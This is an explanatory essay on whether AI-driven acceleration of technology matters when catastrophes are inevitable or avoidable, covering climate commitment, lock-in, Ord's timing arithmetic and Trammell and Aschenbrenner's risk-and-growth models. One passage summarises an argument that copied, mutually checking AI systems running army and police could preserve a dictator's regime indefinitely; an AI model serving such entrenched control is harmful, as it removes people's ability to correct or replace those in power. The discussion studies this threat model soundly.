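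In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. The first atomic bomb test came about six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission. At ten times the speed, governments would have had about eight months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human decisions and institutions to speed up less than technology. A society could then go through the same inventions in the same order but correct fewer of its mistakes.

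In reply to the worry about pace, Hanson suggests that people who care less about the distant future should measure distance by how much has changed, not by the calendar. On this view, if we care little about the strange society of the year 3000, we should care equally little about the same society if it arrives in 2060. This may be reasonable for people who will be dead by 2060, but it is much less comforting to someone born in 2020, who would be 40 when that society arrived and might depend on it for a pension. Hanson himself says that older minds could hope to live off their investments, but that this is far from assured if culture changes fast enough.

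### Warming and extinctions already under way

Much environmental damage would clearly have happened without AI, and some will continue whatever anyone does now. But past emissions probably haven't committed the world to much more warming, contrary to common belief.

If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, two effects would nearly cancel out. The oceans would draw less heat from the air as they warmed, which would tend to raise surface temperatures. Oceans and plants would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which would tend to lower temperatures. In a 2020 study, MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 climate models in which emissions stopped after a total of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Fifty years later, the surface was on average 0.07°C cooler than when emissions stopped, and the models ranged from 0.36°C cooler to 0.29°C warmer.

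The surface would stay about that warm for centuries unless people removed carbon dioxide from the air. Most of the models also leave out some slow processes, such as thawing of frozen soils. Kemp mentions the possibility that a relatively small amount of warming could lock the world into a much hotter "Hothouse Earth". The comparison does not rule this out, especially over longer periods, but it gives no sign that such a process has begun.

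The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives a best estimate of about 0.45°C of surface warming for each further 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. At the 43.3 billion tonnes projected for 2026, each year of emissions adds about 0.02°C. Most future warming therefore depends on future emissions, including any that AI adds or prevents.

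Sea level is different because the deep ocean and ice sheets respond slowly to warming. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that over the next 2,000 years the sea will rise by 2 to 3 metres if warming stops at 1.5°C, by 2 to 6 metres at 2°C, and by 19 to 22 metres at 5°C. Some of the rise is now unavoidable, but people can still decide whether it floods parts of coastal cities or submerges them entirely.

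Some species survive for now but have too little habitat to last. Ecologists call these expected losses an extinction debt. Restoring habitat in time can prevent some of them. If AI speeds up mining or farming in the last forest where a species lives, the species can die out before people restore its habitat, and later restoration won't bring it back.

### What *The Limits to Growth* predicted

People often cite *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as proof that industrial civilisation was always going to collapse. The book reports results from the team's computer model, World3, which links population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the model's "standard run", which assumed that people would go on behaving much as they had, industrial output and population peaked in the twenty-first century and then fell steeply.

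The collapse comes from a delayed feedback. Factories produce the machines that build more factories, so output grows exponentially. As the best ores run out, mines need more of those machines to extract the same amount of metal, leaving fewer to replace the ones that wear out elsewhere. Eventually industry wears out faster than it can rebuild. When the team doubled the supply of resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. When it assumed better technology and early enough limits on population and industrial growth, there was no collapse. The book therefore describes the results of different choices, some of which avoid collapse.

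In 2021, the economist Gaya Herrington compared four later World3 scenarios with real data. The closest matches were a scenario with abundant resources that ends in collapse and one with rapid technological progress that ends in a milder decline. The scenario in which people deliberately stabilise the world matched worst. But the scenarios had barely diverged by 2020, so the data could not show which one the world was following.

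In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data. The new version still overshoots and begins to decline within about a decade. This warning is weaker than it sounds, because a model built to rise and then fall can fit the rise very well and still be wrong about the fall, and adjusting its parameters doesn't change its basic structure. Data from the next ten or twenty years will test the model much better than data from the last fifty have.

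### Bendell's view that collapse has begun

Jem Bendell, a sustainability scholar, has been predicting since 2018 that climate change will cause societal collapse, and he now thinks the collapse is happening. In his late 2025 essay *After the Alarm*, he explains that he left AI out of his book on collapse because he was focusing on data about what is already occurring, not speculation about future technology. If he is right that collapse is already underway, AI arrived too late to have caused it.

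But Bendell doesn't think everything is settled. He rejects technological determinism and describes commercial pressures as "not forces of nature". He expects many technologies to remain in use for some time, and he wants to move his own chatbot to a system that uses less energy. So a person can believe collapse is under way and still think it matters what people do during it.

In 2020, the climate researchers Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt argued that Bendell's earlier work misread the science, for instance by treating runaway warming from Arctic methane as far more likely than the evidence suggested. They agreed that climate change is extremely dangerous, but not that it makes collapse inevitable. The finding that warming would roughly stop when emissions do also supports their view, because warming that had already run away would continue.

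It is harder to tell whether societies have begun to collapse than whether the climate has. Living standards can stagnate for years in a society that later recovers, so a poor decade is consistent with either collapse or recovery. Kemp notes that nobody has made a truly comprehensive scientific assessment of whether ecological crises could end humanity. Writers who have looked at much the same research disagree widely. Mark Lynas concludes that 4°C of warming could threaten global collapse, while David Wallace-Wells guesses that humans will survive any warming we can foresee. Kemp is even less convinced by the more reassuring estimates of Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill. Given this evidence, Bendell's confidence is hard to justify, and so is confidence that collapse will not happen.

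### How a choice becomes hard to reverse

An avoidable outcome can still become permanent, as power stations show. Kemp reports that delay affects the cost and likelihood of meeting a climate target more than anything else, mainly because countries keep investing in equipment that runs on fossil fuels. The IPCC estimated in 2022 that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if it ran for its usual lifetime. That would add about 0.3°C of warming. The owners could close it early, but they would lose money, and each new plant gives somebody else a reason to oppose closures. Developers are adding to this problem by building gas plants for data centres.

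A simple game illustrates this kind of path dependence. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw raises that colour's share from one-half to two-thirds. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a single draw changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share always settles, but nobody can predict where, because every final share is equally likely at the start. Technologies and customs behave similarly when people adopt them because others already have.

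Suppose some reformers want more blue balls and need a few years to collect and add ten. If the urn holds 20 balls by then, 5 of them blue, the reformers raise the blue share from 25 percent to 50. If faster drawing has filled the urn with 200 balls, 50 of them blue, adding ten raises the share from 25 percent to less than 29. Faster drawing reduces the reformers' effect because they still need the same few years to collect their ten balls.

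Real institutions are more complicated than urns, but some have lasted a very long time. The geneticist David Reich reports evidence that many groups in India have married almost entirely among themselves for thousands of years. Other societies that speakers of Indo-European languages conquered also had hereditary classes, but nothing comparable survived in Greece or Rome. This suggests, though it cannot prove, that the Indian caste system did not have to last, even though people found it very hard to remove once it had.

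### How AI could bring lock-in sooner

AI could speed up the early choices that shape later ones. If companies and governments reorganise around AI within a few years, the rules and suppliers they choose first may become the ones everyone else has to work with. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some opportunities to close early, so they don't think people can leave every problem for a future superintelligence to solve. By the time it could help, somebody may already have seized power or claimed disputed resources.

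AI may also affect which beliefs survive. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) proposes that language models learn people's opinions, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write next, so that common opinions could become more common each time. The paper reports sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in real ChatGPT conversations after new versions were released. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or change what people ask for, and less variety in chatbot conversations does not show that a society's beliefs have become fixed.

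The most extreme possibility is that AI could preserve a dictator's regime after the dictator dies. Dictatorships have usually had trouble with succession because the next leader may want something else. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to continue his regime in Spain, but within two years of Franco's death in 1975, the new king had overseen free elections. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove this weakness. A ruler could store detailed instructions in AI systems that do not age, keep many copies, and have the copies check one another for changes. If those systems also ran the army and the police, the regime might last as long as its machines did.

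For this to work, the AI systems would have to follow the ruler's wishes reliably in situations nobody foresaw, and developers do not yet know how to guarantee that. A rival power or a natural disaster could also bring the regime down. But it would not have to last millions of years to be terrible for the people who lived under it.

AI can also make some old choices easier to undo. Organisations often keep outdated systems because replacing them would cost too much. AI coding agents can now rewrite old programs that a bank or a tax office could not afford to replace. Where cost was the main obstacle, people may soon be able to reverse decisions that had seemed permanent.

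## What a speed-up is worth if the ending is fixed

If Hanson is right, AI changes only the date of the outcomes people fear. Changing the date can still do real harm or good, depending on what sets it.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, published by Forethought, Ord distinguishes two kinds of certain ending. Some come at a set date however fast a society develops, such as the sun burning out. Economists call these end dates exogenous. They call an end date endogenous if it depends on how far development has gone, so that a society that develops faster reaches it sooner. Ord's examples of this second kind include a civilisation that uses up its resources too early, collapses under its own bureaucracy or destroys itself in a nuclear war.

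### Getting a year ahead

Ord imagines a burst of progress that leaves everything one year ahead of schedule, including science, the economy, laws and morals. Progress then returns to its old pace, but the world stays a year ahead. Ord guesses that gaining that year might take as much work as everyone now alive does in a year.

Suppose that quality of life stands at 100 today and rises by 1 a year for 100 years, when humanity comes to an end. It averages 150 over the century, so the total is 15,000. If all progress moves forward by a year, quality starts at 101 instead, and each year is 1 point better than it would have been. The result depends on the end date:

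- If the end date stays put, people get 100 years that are each 1 point better, a total gain of 100.
- If the end also comes a year sooner, people get only 99 better years, which adds 99 points. But they lose the final year, which would have been worth 199.5. The total loss is 100.5.

The first year of the original course, in which quality rises from 100 to 101, was also worth 100.5. This is no coincidence.

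### Why the shape of the curve doesn't matter

If the first year is worth A and the other 99 years together are worth B, the original course is worth A + B. A world one year ahead starts at the second year's quality and continues from there, so it skips A. If it also ends a year sooner, it is worth only B, a loss of A.

If the end date doesn't change, the world gets one more year at the end, at the quality it would have reached next. If C is the value of that year, the total is B + C, so the change is C − A, which here is 200.5 − 100.5 = 100.

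B appears in every total, so it cancels out when the totals are compared. Whether quality rises, stagnates or dips for centuries in between, bringing the whole course forward by a year, ending included, reduces the total by exactly the value of the first year. Ord compares it to skipping "a good early track on an album", which gets the listener to the best songs sooner but means hearing one fewer song.

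People alive today live through the coming year at the quality they would otherwise have had a year later. The missing year comes at the end, so the people who lose it are those who would have been alive then, not anyone alive today.

The argument works only if the skipped year would have been worth living. If the world today contains more bad than good, skipping a year of it is an improvement. Someone who gives weight to animals might think it does, and *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, notes that on this view factory farming could make technology's overall effect negative. But this would be a strange reason to celebrate progress, since it depends on progress having made things terrible so far.

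The argument also assumes that the value of different years can be added up. In the example, the skipped year was the worst of the hundred, so losing it raises the average quality of the years people live through from 150 to about 150.5. Anyone who cares only about that average would welcome the change. Ord leaves such views out of his framework and accepts that his argument doesn't apply to some of them. The value of progress then depends on a dispute in population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people.

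A fixed date does not guarantee a gain either. If humanity's last years were worse than the present, perhaps because its energy supply was shrinking as the stars burned out, C would be smaller than A. An end date can also depend on both the calendar and development. If a year's progress brought the end forward by only six months, the loss in the example would be a negligible 0.4 points.

Ord thinks economists have missed the problem because they usually model progress as continuing forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. This reminds him of a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Each year gains by taking from the next, and in an endless future there is no last year to bear the loss.

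### Endings that people survive

Most outcomes that people fear from AI would not kill everyone. Ord suggests that the same reasoning applies to a worldwide tyranny that permanently lowers the quality of life. The value of faster progress then depends on whether it makes the tyranny begin sooner.

Suppose in the example humanity survives the hundredth year, but a tyranny takes over and holds quality at 20 until the sun burns out. Progress that brings the takeover forward by a year replaces one year of today's life, worth 100.5, with one more year of tyranny, worth 20, for a loss of 80.5. If life after the change were better than life now, an earlier date would be a gain. So even someone who is sure automation will end paid work has to know how people would live afterwards before deciding whether sooner is worse.

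### Which kind of end date is more likely

Advancing progress always skips a year at today's quality, and it adds a year at the end only if the end date stays put. On average, then, it is worthwhile if

chance that the date is fixed to the calendar × value of the added final year > value of the skipped year.

If humanity's final years would be ten times as good as the present, a chance of just over 10 percent is enough. Ord regards this as a promising way to defend progress. In the example, where the final years are only about twice as good, the chance must be about 50 percent.

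*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* defends progress along these lines. A civilisation that lasts until an outside cause destroys it has survived everything it invented, so it has probably spread widely and governed itself well. Such futures may therefore hold most of the value, and faster progress improves them. But the post also gives an example in which slowing down is better, because self-inflicted endings are 15 times as likely as outside ones, while futures with outside endings are only 10 times as valuable.

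Ord's formula gives the same answer if "10 times as valuable" describes the final year. A 1-in-16 chance of a year worth ten present years is worth about 0.6 of a present year, which is less than the value of the year skipped. But the post mostly compares the total value of whole futures, which depends partly on their length. A longer future doesn't strengthen the case for speeding up, because the speed-up still adds only one year at the end.

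The timing of the trends that AI might hasten depends mostly on development. Warming depends on how much carbon people have emitted, and according to Hanson, wages collapse once somebody finds a way to multiply workers quickly. Ord cites fossil evidence that natural events have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given century. So if humanity ends within the next few hundred years, people will probably have caused it, and faster progress may well have brought it forward.

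### Advancements, speed-ups, gains and enhancements

Ord compares four idealised changes to humanity's future, one of which is to move everything forward by a year. The results below come from applying each change to the course that starts at 100 and rises by 1 a year for a century.

| Ord's term | What changes | Result if the end date stays put | Result if the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|---|
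| Advancement | Everything happens a year earlier | +100 | −100.5 |
| Speed-up | Everything happens 1 percent faster | +50 | −148.5 |
| Gain | Every year is 1 point better | +100 | Does not arise |
| Enhancement | Every year is 1 percent better | +150 | Does not arise |

In the table, "speed-up" has Ord's narrower meaning, a permanently faster pace. In the example, the lead grows from zero to one year by the end, so the speed-up adds half as much as being a year ahead from the start. If the faster pace also brings the end sooner, people still pass through every level of quality but spend 1 percent less time at each, so they lose 1 percent of 15,000.

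In a comment in Tremlett (2025), *Summary thread*, Ord writes that people who talk about speed-ups usually mean advancements. Permanent speed-ups are hard to bring about because somebody else would probably have made the same change later. For example, someone who introduces a better way of organising research may only bring forward the date when everyone adopts it.

A gain or an enhancement makes the years better without changing when anything happens. Their opposites matter for AI because they can do lasting harm even if the ending is fixed. Ord's examples of a gain include saving a species or a work of art, provided its value grows with the time it survives. If AI helps a mining company destroy the last habitat of a species that would otherwise have lasted as long as humanity, the world is poorer in every later year. That is worse than losing the species a decade before it would have died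 out anyway.

The value of an advancement does not grow with the length of the future. If quality in the example reached 200 and stayed there for a million years, getting a year ahead would still add about 100 points if the end date were fixed, and subtract 100.5 if the end also came a year earlier. A gain of 1 point in quality throughout that period would add a million points.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

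A second way to do these sums starts with a particular condition, such as a tyranny, a law or a technology, and works out how much of it an event is responsible for. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, split the answer into three parts:

- Significance is the average value that the condition adds, or takes away, per year.
- Persistence is how long the condition lasts.
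- Contingency is the share of that time for which the condition would not have existed without the event.

The effect of the event is roughly the three multiplied together.

*Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency*, a forum post about the framework, illustrates the first two parts with the example of Oslo choosing whether to fund flu vaccines or snow sculptures in its parks. Both would matter for one winter, but the vaccines would probably matter more, so they have greater significance. Stone sculptures might be less pretty than snow ones but would last longer, so they have greater persistence.

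Contingency is easiest to see in inventions. The telephone has been enormously significant and has lasted for a century and a half, but it depended little on Bell, since Gray's lawyers filed papers on the same day as Bell's. The choice of the QWERTY keyboard layout matters little, but it has lasted nearly as long as the telephone, and another layout could easily have taken its place.

Now take a tyranny that lasts a million years and makes each year 80 points worse. Suppose that it was coming anyway, that AI brought its start forward by ten years, and that its end date did not move. AI is responsible for ten of the million years, so the contingency is 10 ÷ 1,000,000, or one part in 100,000. The harm that AI did is

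80 × 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 800 points,

which is simply ten years of tyranny. If the tyranny lasted two million years, its persistence would double and its contingency would halve, and the answer would still be 800. But if the tyranny would never have arisen without AI, its contingency would be 1 and the harm would be 80 million points.

The calculation can overstate the harm if the condition also ends sooner. A tyranny that began and ended ten years early would last just as long, so its victims would suffer at different dates but for the same total time. Multiplying the three numbers would still give a harm of 800, because the calculation counts the ten years added at the start and leaves out the ten removed at the end. MacAskill and colleagues describe the framework as a useful heuristic and accept that other versions, or another framework altogether, will suit some cases better.

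### Ten years in a human life

Ten extra years are one part in 100,000 of a million years of tyranny, but a much larger share of the tyranny that one person lives through. Suppose a woman of 50 will live to 85. If the tyranny had begun in 30 years, as originally due, she would have spent her last five years under it. If AI brings it forward to 20 years from now, she spends 15 years under it, and AI is responsible for two-thirds of what she suffers. For a man who lives past the new date but would have died before the original one, AI is responsible for all of it.

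The same applies to good outcomes. A cure that arrives ten years early has almost no effect on the history of medicine, but it saves the people who would have died waiting. Bostrom has considered the timing of advanced AI from the standpoint of people now alive. Ten years across a population of eight billion is 80 billion years of human life. Those years count in both frameworks, and they look small only in comparison with what would be at stake if the ending could change.

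### Counting later years for less

Ord gives a year of good life the same weight whenever it occurs. Economists often apply a discount rate, which reduces the weight of a benefit by a set percentage for each year people must wait for it. In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a thread on the Progress Forum, one commenter's first reaction was that Ord had assumed a rate of zero.

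The discount rate can determine whether a speed-up is a net gain or a net loss, because the improved years come before the missing one. In the example where the end comes a year sooner, a rate of 1 percent a year shrinks the loss from 100.5 points to about 11, and a rate of 2 percent turns it into a gain of about 16. The break-even rate is about 1.3 percent.

Ord accepts that there are good reasons to discount money. People can invest it in the meantime, and later generations will probably be richer and so benefit less from each extra dollar. But neither reason applies to quality of life itself. That leaves pure time preference, which is wanting good things to come sooner. People may feel this way about their own treats, but Ord cites experiments in which they were roughly indifferent to when other people received a benefit. In the Forethought essay, he says a case for progress based on such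 impatience amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

He seems right that a person's date of birth should not decide how much their life counts. Another participant in the Progress Forum thread suggests a discount rate slightly above zero because humanity may not survive to enjoy later benefits. That rate accounts for the risk of humanity ending in any given year, so the argument doesn't apply if the end is certain to come on a known date.

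### Less time to prepare

The burst of progress Ord describes also brings preparations forward, but AI may speed up a harmful change without speeding up preparations for it. The change may then do more damage when it comes.

Suppose that automation is bound to end most paid work in 20 years, and that a country is building a public fund to support the people who lose their jobs. Quality of life is 100 now and will fall to 80 if the fund is complete when the change comes. If AI brings the change forward by ten years and the fund is ready anyway, people spend ten years at 80 instead of 100, a loss of 200 points. If the fund is only half built and the country never makes up the shortfall, quality of life falls to 60. Over a period of 70 years from now, people then lose a further 20 points in each of the 60 years after the change, or 1,200 points, which is six times the loss from the earlier date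 alone.

In this example, paid work was going to end regardless, but a completed fund would have prevented some of the poverty that followed. So even if AI only hastens an inevitable event, the speed-up can affect how much people suffer from it.

The danger that faster progress will leave people less time to prepare arises mainly when a disaster's date depends on how fast society develops. If the date is fixed, faster progress gives people more to prepare with. If a supervolcano is going to erupt in 2100 whatever anyone does, a society that is ten years more advanced by then may have larger food stores and better ways to grow crops without sunlight, so more people would survive the eruption.

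## What a speed-up is worth if survival depends on it

If people can still avoid a catastrophe, the pace of change may affect whether it happens. The most detailed work on this is *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner began the work in 2019, and later worked at OpenAI and founded an AI investment fund. The paper argues that people who want humanity to survive should usually want technology to advance faster. This argument works well for some dangers and badly for others, and AI seems to involve both.

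### Adding up the danger

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call X, is the sum of the hazard rate over all future time. The chance that the catastrophe never comes is

e^(−X),

where e is about 2.718. A hazard rate of 1 percent a year for 50 years, followed by complete safety, gives X = 0.5 and a 61 percent chance of survival. X is not itself a probability and can be greater than 1. When X is 3, the chance of survival is 5 percent.

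If the hazard rate never falls below some fixed level, X is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but less than a 1-in-20,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Lasting survival is possible only if the world becomes safer quickly enough for the total to stay finite. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only catastrophes that people cause, leaving out the much smaller natural risk.)

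### Danger that lasts as long as a situation does

State risk is danger that lasts as long as the world stays in a given condition. A world with large nuclear arsenals and no reliable way to prevent their use faces this risk every year. Suppose such a danger has a 1 percent chance of proving fatal each year, and better technology would end it after 50 years. If society gets there twice as fast, the danger lasts 25 years, the sum of the yearly risks (X) falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of survival rises from 61 percent to 78 percent.

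The same reasoning works when the hazard rate varies along the way. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. The time a society spends on a small step in technology, dA, is the size of the step divided by the speed of progress, dA/dt. So

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA.

The first integral sums the danger over years and the second over levels. A society that keeps advancing passes through the same levels at any pace. If it moves through any level faster, it spends less time there, which makes X smaller.

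A speed-up can therefore raise the risk in the near term while improving the overall odds of survival. Suppose society faces 20 years of risk at 0.5 percent a year, then 40 years at 1 percent, then safety. X is again 0.5. If society gets through the milder stage in 10 years, the worse one begins sooner, and the risk over the next 20 years adds up to 0.15 instead of 0.1. But X falls to 0.45, and the chance of survival rises to 64 percent. People who care mainly about the next 20 years would still be right to resist this speed-up. In slides for a 2025 talk on *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise conclude that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

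When X is infinite, a temporary speed-up removes a finite amount of danger from an infinite total, so catastrophe remains certain. The speed-up may still hasten or delay it, as with the end dates that Ord says depend on development.

A permanent speed-up can make an infinite X finite. Suppose the hazard rate halves whenever technology doubles. If technology improves by the same amount each year, the hazard rate falls too slowly and X is infinite. But if technology improves by the same percentage each year, X is finite and humanity has a chance of surviving.

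Permanent stagnation, by contrast, keeps the hazard rate where it is forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would then have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If this kept happening, they would presumably fail to survive one of those standoffs eventually.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, uses this to argue against any pause in technology, but a pause is not permanent stagnation. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year pause adds 0.01 to X, which lowers the chance of survival by about 1 percent of its value. People might reasonably accept that added risk if they used the ten years to prevent a larger danger.

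### Danger that comes from the next step

Transition risk comes from moving to a new condition, such as trying out a new technology, and ends once people have made the move and survived. In a comment on leopold's (2019) forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which presented the first draft, riceissa compared the question to whether to walk or run in the rain. Running keeps a person drier because less rain has time to fall on them. But if the drops hung motionless in the air, someone crossing a field would hit the same number at any speed.

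Suppose the future contains ten dangerous experiments, each with a 5 percent chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving them all is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 percent, whether they take a decade or a century. The economist Chad Jones has modelled dangerous technology this way, as a game of Russian roulette. A society can improve its odds by skipping some of the experiments.

The spacing of experiments does matter if haste makes each one riskier. Researchers may have no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, or the same few inspectors may have to check twice as many laboratories. If doubling the pace raised the risk of each experiment from 5 percent to 10, the chance of surviving all ten would fall from 60 percent to 35. Speed itself also causes the harm in rate-induced tipping, though there a system fails because it cannot keep up with change.

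Trammell and Aschenbrenner express how speed affects risk with a single exponent, ζ (zeta). If the yearly hazard grows in proportion to the pace raised to the power ζ, doubling the pace multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of years needed for the same progress, so the cumulative risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1). Doubling the pace therefore doubles the cumulative risk when ζ is 2 and leaves it unchanged when ζ is 1. When ζ is below 1, going faster is safer.

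AI poses both a state risk, from widely available systems that can help people make weapons, and a transition risk, from the first use of a system much more capable than any before it. Trammell suggested in the 2020 forum discussion that most of today's hazard comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles. If today's risk were 1 percent a century, he guessed, stopping growth might lower it only to about 0.8 percent. But he also said that most of the much higher risk Ord estimates for this century comes from technology that does not exist yet. By that account, a speed-up would shorten our exposure to a fairly mild danger but bring on a more serious one sooner.

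### The safest pace

A simple formula combines the two effects. Let r be the pace of progress, with r = 1 for today's pace. State risk shrinks as the pace rises, and transition risk grows if haste makes experiments more dangerous:

X(r) = a/r + br.

Here a is the state risk and b is the transition risk, both at today's pace. Transition risk that doesn't depend on speed would add a constant, which would make survival less likely but would not change which pace is safest.

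X is lowest where a small increase in pace removes exactly as much state risk as it adds in transition risk. The slope of the curve, −a/r² + b, is then zero, so the safest pace is

r = √(a/b).

Take a = 0.5, as in the example of 50 dangerous years, and b = 0.125. The safest pace is then twice today's.

| Pace | State risk | Transition risk | X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 1 | 0.0625 | 1.0625 | 35% |
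| Today's | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 54% |
| Twice today's | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Four times today's | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 54% |
| Eight times today's | 0.0625 | 1 | 1.0625 | 35% |

Doubling its speed helps a society at today's pace but hurts one already going twice as fast. If b were 2 instead of 0.125, the safest pace would be half of today's.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have moved towards this framing. In 2024 they mainly asked whether acceleration lowers risk, and answered that it usually does, though they allowed that its effect on transition risk is ambiguous. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they look for the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk, and conclude that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage that 2PM quotes from the new version, they explain that the safest rate can be finite when experiments become disproportionately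 riskier with speed, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

That is a good argument against stopping forever, but a much weaker one for going faster than today, because a growth rate of a tenth of a percent is also above zero. Nobody has measured a or b for the whole world, but people can change b. If better testing cut b to a quarter of its value, the safest pace would double.

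### When safety runs on its own clock

The case for speed also assumes that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which danger grows with technology, while an independent set of policies and tools makes the world safer over time, at the same rate however fast technology advances.

Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time in years and a higher k means faster growth. The safeguards divide the danger by (1 + t)². Scaling their hazard rate down to a tenth, to give more convenient numbers, makes it

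0.1 × (1 + t)^(k − 2).

When k is below 1, X is 0.1 ÷ (1 − k). With k = 0.5, X is 0.2 and the chance of lasting survival is 82 percent. With k = 1.5, X is infinite and lasting survival is impossible.

| | After 24 years | After 99 years | After 399 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower technology (k = 0.5) | 85% | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Faster technology (k = 1.5) | 45% | 17% | 2% | 0% |

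The hazard rate falls every year in both cases, but with faster technology it falls too slowly. After 99 years it is still 1 percent a year, a hundred times higher than with slower technology. People living through the faster course could still truthfully say that the world was getting safer. Milder accelerations also lower the chance of survival, to 67 percent at k = 0.75.

This fits the worry that AI is advancing faster than laws and treaties. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) likewise lists late regulation and competition between companies among the reasons making AI safe is so hard.

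The counterexample is extreme because its safeguards do not respond to technology at all. AI can also help people design vaccines, find software flaws and draft rules, and a frightening new system may prompt a government to act. If the faster technology also improved the safeguards, so that they divided the danger by (1 + t)³ instead of (1 + t)², the chance of survival would return to 82 percent. If the whole slower course, safeguards included, ran at double speed, X would halve to 0.1 and the chance would rise to 90 percent.

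Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore limit their result to a "sector-neutral" acceleration, and say that promoting vaccines while discouraging ways to engineer pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research. *AI acceleration*, an article about the 2024 draft in the newsletter Faster, please!, ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be "the biggest risk of all". The draft does not support this, because speeding up a single technology is the kind of unbalanced change that the counterexample describes.

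### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Even a balanced speed-up improves the chance of lasting survival only if the world is going to become safe. To explain why it might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add an imaginary planner who decides how much a society should give up for safety. The society could consume an amount A, which grows with technology. The planner lets it consume a share x and gives up the rest, by banning dangerous products or paying for protection such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

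constant × A^α × x^β.

Better technology raises the hazard rate, and a lower x reduces it. In the paper's illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and consumption stays the same, x halves. The hazard rate is then multiplied by 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2, so a society can halve the danger by forgoing only the extra consumption that the new technology would have allowed.

Whether the planner will choose this depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, however rich people become. With γ = 1.5, on a scale where 0 is a life no better than death and 2 is the maximum, consuming 4 units scores 1, 16 units scores 1.5 and 100 units scores 1.8. A rich society therefore loses little enjoyment by giving up some consumption, compared with what it would lose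 in a catastrophe.

In the model, the planner spends nothing on safety at first, because people are poor and value each extra unit of consumption highly, and the hazard rate rises as technology advances. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts cutting x, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets. Economists had already proposed a similar curve for pollution, which may grow as a country industrialises and shrink once its people can afford clean air.

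If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting survival. If γ is 1 or less, the planner keeps accepting too much danger for ever-higher consumption, and catastrophe is certain. Most estimates of γ are above 1, though they are based on how people handle money and risk in their own lives.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world that begins in 1949. They set the hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year today and let it peak around the middle of this century. In this simulation, the chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. They chose some of the inputs to make the graph clear, so this figure is a baseline for testing a speed-up rather than a forecast. If technology jumped ten years ahead today, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

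So even in the case most favourable to speed, ten years of progress add less than one percentage point to the chance of survival. If the jump carried more than about a 1.1 percent risk of catastrophe, it would do more harm than good. Many AI researchers think the risk from building very advanced AI is higher than that.

The planner's response can also make faster progress less dangerous. A system that tests wastewater for new viruses protects against ten risky experiments as well as against one. If all safety measures worked like this, faster progress could lower total risk even when it made each experiment riskier. But protective equipment protects only the laboratory that has it, so each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their formula overstates how much safety effort works like wastewater testing.

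The model also does not support leaving technology alone. In the model, growth makes the world safer largely because richer people accept severe restrictions. In the long run of the simulation, the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy halves about every 58 years, although total consumption still grows.

### Governments that compete

Carl Shulman, who writes on existential risk, objected that an earlier version treated safety policy as a single decision by all of humanity, which he called "assuming away approximately all of the problem". If humanity made decisions that way, he argued, there would be no nuclear arsenals, and the world would have been ready to stop COVID-19 after SARS. But even the largest country contains only a fraction of the people a catastrophe would kill, and politicians care more about their own terms of office.

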